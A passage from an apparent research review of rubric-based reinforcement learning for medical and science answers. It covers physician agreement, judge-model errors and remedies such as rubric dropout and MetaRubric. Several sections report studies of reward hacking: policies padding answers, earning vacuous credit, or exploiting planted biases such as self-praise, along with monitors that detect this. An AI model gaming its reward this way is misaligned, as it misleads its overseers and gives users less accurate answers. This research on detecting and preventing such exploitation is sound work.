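General criteria can cover unexpected errors, but they rely on the judge's own knowledge. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses 29 reusable criteria, covering subjects including harmful advice, contraindications and dose adjustment.

The training data may also contain no penalties. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula allows items with negative weights, but every weight in their datasets was positive, so that part of the formula had no effect.

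### How far physicians agree about harm

A penalty needs a reasonably clear standard of harm, and physicians don't always share one. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether responses met particular criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 19.2% of those about hedging. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians choosing at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so their actual agreement is only moderately better than chance.

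Differences in how strict individuals were explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Rubric writers may therefore be able to reduce disagreement somewhat by using questions that give enough information about the patient.

A judge model can come close to this limited standard. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians on emergency referrals as well as the average physician did. Both scored 0.65 on a measure that balances met and unmet verdicts. On hedging, the model scored 0.61 and physicians scored 0.66.

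Two other studies measured agreement about harm more directly. For *IatroBench*, two physicians rated the harm from omissions in 100 responses, with moderate agreement (weighted kappa 0.578). In Wu and colleagues' study, three physicians' ratings on a nine-point scale fell within a three-point band for 95.5% of the actions considered appropriate or inappropriate. The measures aren't directly comparable, and a three-point band is generous. Still, physicians can probably agree more easily on whether one action would harm a patient than on how much harm a whole response would do, which favours penalties for specific actions.

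### Laboratory advice

Anyone writing a laboratory rubric has the same choice between checking for warnings, which are easy to detect, and checking for errors that take knowledge to recognize. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Hazard | A standard sentence is enough | The judge has to understand the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible reagents | Warns against mixing incompatible chemicals | Keeps apart the reagents in this plan that react dangerously |
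| Protective equipment | Mentions gloves and eye protection | Chooses gloves that resist the solvent in use |
| Waste | Says to follow local disposal rules | Assigns each waste product to a compatible container |
| Scale-up | Advises care with larger quantities | Accounts for the extra heat and slower cooling |

The scale-up criterion depends on the ratio of surface area to volume. If a vessel keeps its shape but holds 100 times as much, its surface area grows only about 22 times, so each litre has roughly a fifth of the surface through which to lose heat. A reaction that stays cool in a small flask may therefore overheat in a large one, and a reader would not learn this from a general warning to be careful.

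*LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests this kind of knowledge with 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace-safety rules and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios in which models have to identify hidden hazards and respond to dangerous situations. All 19 models made mistakes, and the researchers found that models adapted poorly to complex scenarios.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, substantially improved the smaller models. This suggests they lacked knowledge or practice that training can supply. The result doesn't show whether penalties in reinforcement learning would make their experimental plans safer.

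The multiple-choice questions could provide a training reward without a judge model, because a program can check the chosen option. But they are explicitly about hazards, whereas a researcher's request for a way to make a compound requires the policy to identify the hazard unprompted while producing a useful plan.

A program could also check part of the plan itself by comparing the chemicals assigned to each container with a table of incompatible classes. This check would work even if the judge model knew little chemistry, and adding a disclaimer would not help a plan pass. It would miss hazardous by-products that aren't listed in the plan, so a judge with the relevant knowledge would still have to read the plan.

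## Where the reward inherits the judge model's weaknesses

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without writing better answers. It can learn what the judge model credits by mistake, or it can meet the criteria properly while its answers get worse in ways that no criterion covers. A better judge model prevents only the first problem. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed an experiment to measure the two problems separately.

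### Two training judges and a panel

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub, the collection of model-written criteria described earlier. In each field, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. They changed nothing else between runs. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics, but these grades were not used in the reward. If the training judge's score rises and the panel's does not, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

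The table shows how well four candidate judges agreed with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained policy.| Verdicts | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: agreement | 92.6% | 92.1% | 82.9% | 61.9% |
| Medicine: false positives | 4.4% | 4.8% | 10.3% | 37.1% |
| Medicine: false negatives | 3.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Science: agreement | 93.0% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 67.5% |
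| Science: false positives | 4.1% | 5.5% | 19.8% | 31.0% |
| Science: false negatives | 2.9% | 2.4% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

These errors are shares of all verdicts, so a judge's three figures for each field add up to 100%. The share of unmet criteria that a judge credits is higher. In science, the panel gave the untrained policy about 30% of the available points. If about 70% of the criteria were unmet, GPT-OSS-120B credited roughly 8% of those, GPT-4o-mini roughly 28% and Qwen3-30B-A3B roughly 44%. (A Qwen3 model of the same size graded the research plans of Goel and colleagues, and its scores kept rising after a stronger judge's had levelled off.)

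The panel is only a stand-in for human experts. The researchers compared all the judges with experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B did as well, at about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Yet each panel member agreed with the other two 95 to 97% of the time. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the experts graded different answers, but the contrast suggests that the panel members share some errors, so the panel may be wrong when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B.

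### How much of the new credit is wrong

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits.

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria in the earlier penicillin rubric, on pressure inside the cell (weight 4), *Mycoplasma* (2) and human cells having no peptidoglycan (5). If all three panel members reject the last one because the response only says that human cells "are different", the rate is 5 out of the 11 newly credited points, or 45%. The researchers pooled the weights over 300 test questions in each field.

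| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was wrong in both fields. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better in medicine, where the share of new credit that was wrong again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

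These rates are far above the false-positive shares in the first table because they leave out every criterion whose verdict did not change. Some new credit is also unrelated to learning, since the policy may word an answer differently at the next check, or the judge may change its verdict on a borderline criterion. As real improvement slows, such chance credits make up more of the total, which could by itself raise the exploitation rate.

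The scores from other judges are therefore better evidence of harm. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250 and then fell to 36.0% by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the policy's score similarly rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7% at step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. Each curve comes from a single training run, so the HealthBench drop with the weak judge would be weak evidence without the similar drop in the panel's score.

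### Three ways to credit an unmet criterion

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence description of the judge's error in each of 53,447 cases from the four runs where a judge wrongly gave credit. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Response that the judge credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | States that making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen gives off heat and that a higher temperature therefore lowers the yield at equilibrium | "The reaction gives off heat." |
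| Treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Says to take blood cultures before the first dose of antibiotics | "Take blood cultures and start antibiotics." |
| Accepts a related idea or the right topic | 29.4% | States that the mutation weakens the enzyme's binding to its substrate | "The mutation lowers the enzyme's maximum rate." |

In each example, the response omits or gets wrong the part that takes more knowledge. A policy can learn to say that a reaction gives off heat and reuse the sentence on many questions, but it has to infer the effect on the yield from the heat. If an answer that only mentions the heat earns the same credit as one that also infers the effect on the yield, the update does not favour the second answer.

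The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental difficulty in grading with rubrics. But they had told GPT-5.4 to describe the logical structure of each error without its subject matter, which would make errors from different judges and fields look alike.

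The judges' instructions already said to credit a criterion only if the response met all of it. The one exception was that a response did not need to contain every item listed after "such as", "for example" or "including". A plan with some other control could therefore get credit for a criterion that asks for "suitable controls, including a solvent-only group". The panel had the same instructions, so the exploitation rate would not include this kind of credit.

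### What judges prefer without the rubric

For the second problem, the researchers took the medical policy that they had trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. The panel models judged the pairs once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (The paper's table of counts, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%.)

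The next table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without a rubric still had instructions that favoured short answers. They were told to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A reader who wanted a thorough overview might disagree with the overall rating, but the fall in correctness is harder to dismiss. On the judges' scale, 5 means one or two incorrect claims and 3 means three or four, so the trained policy made roughly one more false claim per answer.

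The overall rating fell less with the strong judge. It dropped by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak judge. But even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

### Criteria for presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics themselves pushed the policy this way. Presence-based criteria are met when a response contains something, and absence-based criteria are met when it avoids something, such as a false claim. A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions into these two types.

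| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
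| No breach of a stated limit | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% fits neither group. These shares depend on how criteria are classified. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), for example, counts a criterion as absence-based if it contains even one prohibition, even when the rest requires content. Still, no reasonable convention would eliminate a ten-to-one imbalance.

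The ratio means that the reward does little to discourage errors. The policy gained about 13 points of reward out of 100 from presence-based criteria, and it would have lost only about 4 if it had stopped meeting absence-based criteria altogether. Among content criteria, it improved most on safety disclaimers and topic mentions, which need the least knowledge, and least on specific statements. Even so, the share of specific statements it made rose by more than half, and an accurate judge gives those points only when a model states the right fact.

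*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from the same collection that demands far more content than the question needs. The question is at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The answer is between one and four years, but the rubric has 16 criteria. These include the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Another criterion requires a brief, direct statement of the age range, but a policy trained on many such rubrics would be unlikely to learn to be brief.

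This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train a policy on rubrics that gave more weight to absence-based criteria to see whether its answers stayed accurate. On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points. They link the weaker effects on HealthBench to its better-balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. That balance cannot explain the small drop in this rating, because the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges did not see them.

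### Longer answers

Over the same training run, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the researchers compared different checkpoints on the same question, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the policy apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims. If one claim in twenty is wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average and an answer with 60 contains three. The extra errors matter even when the error rate stays the same, because a patient could act on any of them.

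Judges don't necessarily reward length for its own sake. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judge models graded short written answers, and longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Across whole sets of answers, however, a model that wrote about 230 characters per answer averaged 0.875, while one that wrote about 520 averaged 0.868. The judges seem to have rewarded answers for covering more criteria, which usually takes more words. No policy was trained on these verdicts, so the experiment can't show what would happen under prolonged optimisation.

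Training on rubrics can also shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE*, the average answer shrank from 683 to 364 tokens with the reusable criteria described earlier, and to 425 with criteria written by people. The paper warns that a short answer can still exploit the judge. Ye, Yue and colleagues, however, saw answers grow longer with physicians' rubrics, so the source of the criteria doesn't by itself determine whether answers get shorter or longer.

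A designer can penalize length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) subtracts points from answers longer than a reference length, the median for each kind of task, and adds points to shorter ones. An answer with a safety-critical error still scores zero, however short it is. The benchmark only evaluates finished models. In a training reward, a per-character penalty would discourage padding, but it would also discourage necessary warnings that no criterion rewarded.

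### Noticing exploitation during training

A panel of frontier models is too expensive to consult at every step, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They call it the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in view. The average log probability it assigns to the tokens of those answers is then computed with and without the rubric, and the gap is the average without the rubric minus the average with it. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. A later gap of −0.2 would mean that the policy had come closer to writing without the rubric what it writes with it.

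Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked in the middle of training, while the judge's own score peaked at or near the end. For the three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for training to the end. The gap is a reliable warning sign in these runs, although the loss it prevents is small.

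The gap between the policy's answers with and without the rubric can't be used to detect a bad rubric. If the criteria reward padding, the policy pads its answers when it sees the rubric, and the gap shrinks as it learns to pad without seeing it. In training with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, which would normally be a good sign, but judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the untrained model.

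Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made exploitation easier to study by planting a known bias in the judge. Their environment, CHERRL, computes

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular format. A self-praising answer with a rubric score of 0.4 thus earns 0.9 and beats a modest one that scores 0.8. Because the program records both terms, the researchers know when the policy starts to exploit the bias.

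Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the planted bias in six of the eight pairings of a feature with a question set. The table shows the HealthBench results. The untrained model scored 42.8 on that benchmark, and training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4.

| Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Final HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
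| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The policy learned to exploit a bias sooner if the favored feature tended to occur in good answers early in training. Blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers, while self-praise was more common in bad ones, so training initially discouraged it. But the slowest bias to appear did the most damage, and a 400-step trial run would not have revealed it.

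Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training log and compares early answers with late ones. It is given the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted term. It detected all six cases, and on HealthBench its estimate of the starting point was off by at most seven steps. Simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the six. A real judge has many small biases at once, which should be harder to detect than a single bonus worth half a point.

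### Making judge errors harder to exploit

A stronger judge has the largest measured effect on judge errors of any remedy. In the Scale AI experiment, it cut the final exploitation rate in medicine from 65% to about 20% and raised the final HealthBench score by 3.9 points. The usual objection is that stronger judges cost more, and Yang, Guo and colleagues put the price of theirs at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini.

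Their own remedy, rubric dropout, keeps the cheap judge. At each training step, a program removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria before computing the reward. All answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria so that their rewards are comparable. Suppose one answer leads its group only because the judge wrongly credits it on one criterion, while another is slightly better on ten criteria. With 50% dropout, the wrong credit disappears half the time, but the second answer keeps its lead on the other criteria in most draws. Averaged over many draws, dropout leaves the unscaled advantages in the same proportions as before, so any benefit must come mainly from the noise it adds. The researchers present this as intuition and don't claim to have shown the mechanism.

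They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the models on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, using each test's rubrics. The table gives the average scores from Claude over steps 400 to 600, late in training.

| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
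| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are substantial for the largest policy, but the gains in medicine are doubtful. The best gain in medicine, three points for the 4B policy with 50% dropout, comes from one of two runs with that setting. The other run scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout.

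Dropout also only slows the decline. In science, the 8B policy without dropout peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and then lost 21.5 points by step 600. With 50% dropout, it peaked at 69.8 and lost 16.4 points. Stopping any of these runs at its peak would have given a much better policy than 600 steps with dropout, if the peak could be detected. The self-internalization gap might indicate the peak, though nobody has reported trying the two together.

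Redundant criteria in rubrics weaken dropout. If two criteria are nearly the same, independent 50% dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. Block dropout raises this to half by grouping similar criteria and removing them together. In the reported comparisons, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout. The largest gain again comes from the 4B medical policy, but the earlier pair of runs gave the opposite result, 25.1 with blocks and 26.2 without.

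The researchers also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group. Late in training, the medical policy trained this way scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 without any remedy. Because they used a simplified version of the published method, this doesn't show that the original would fail. But it is consistent with the idea that concentrating the reward on a few criteria does more harm when the policy has learned to exploit them.

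### Credit for content that isn't there

Fan and Yoon, whose method of revising criteria appeared earlier, focus on what they call vacuous credit, where a judge credits a response for content that is missing altogether. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could have met it, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general remarks and left the required content in place, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit by only 11 points more than deleting general remarks did. Some deletions may have left traces of the required content, but probably most did not.

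MetaRubric, their training method, has the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required information or action is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. In the earlier example about check-ups after a stent, a remark that guidelines differ between regions might get 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for presence, because the response doesn't include a question about where the patient lives. The criterion then gets 0.1. A response that gives the wrong sample size for a study has the required information but fails on satisfaction.

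The same model gives all three scores, so a judge that wrongly credits a response with missing content could repeat the error in all three. Asking the judge directly whether the content is present seems to help somewhat. Without the checks on presence and support, the four-billion-parameter policy's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard fell by 1.2 points from 13.0. To reduce the dependence on the judge, Fan and Yoon add a second reward. A small language model reads only the response and answers multiple-choice questions about the facts the response should contain, and a program checks the answers.

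On PubMedQA, which has fixed answers, MetaRubric raised the accuracy of three policies by 6 to 20 points over ordinary GRPO. The gain is less impressive because the training rubric includes the correct answer to each question, so part of the reward is a comparison with a reference. Other training algorithms also closed most of the gap between GRPO and MetaRubric. With the four-billion-parameter policy, Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, reached 76.6%, compared with 72.4% for GRPO and 78.4% for MetaRubric. On HealthBench-Hard, Dr. GRPO scored 13.3, slightly ahead of MetaRubric. Each result comes from one run.

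### Penalties for what the rubric omits

Dropout and the check on presence can't supply a missing criterion. If no criterion mentions padding, removing half of them at random doesn't make padding costly. MetaRubric does contain two terms that apply to the whole response:

reward = min(rubric score, support) × (1 + Q) / 2,

where support measures how well the evidence backs all the response's claims, and Q is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. Suppose a long answer has a rubric score of 0.9, support of 0.6 and a Q of 0.5. It earns 0.45. A shorter one with a rubric score of 0.7, support of 0.95 and a Q of 0.9 earns about 0.67. Under the rubric alone, the long answer would have won. These terms address exactly the qualities that fell in the Scale AI experiment, but Fan and Yoon kept Q in every version they tested, so its effect is unknown.

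Other remedies change the rubric or how it produces a score. Conjunctive grouping acts only on what the criteria mention, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds the failure clauses described earlier. Rubric repair, as in *Rubric Armor*, can add a missing criterion before training if an attack happens to expose the gap. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model revise the criteria and scoring rules every five steps, but they tested this only on writing and role-play.

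False claims that nobody predicted are the hardest omission to fix in a rubric for scientific answers, because general criteria, such as a support score, depend on what the judge knows. Mahmoud and colleagues propose giving more weight to absence-based criteria and adding penalties for specific faults. A fair test would have judges who don't see the rubric, preferably experts, compare the resulting policy's answers with those of the model it started from.
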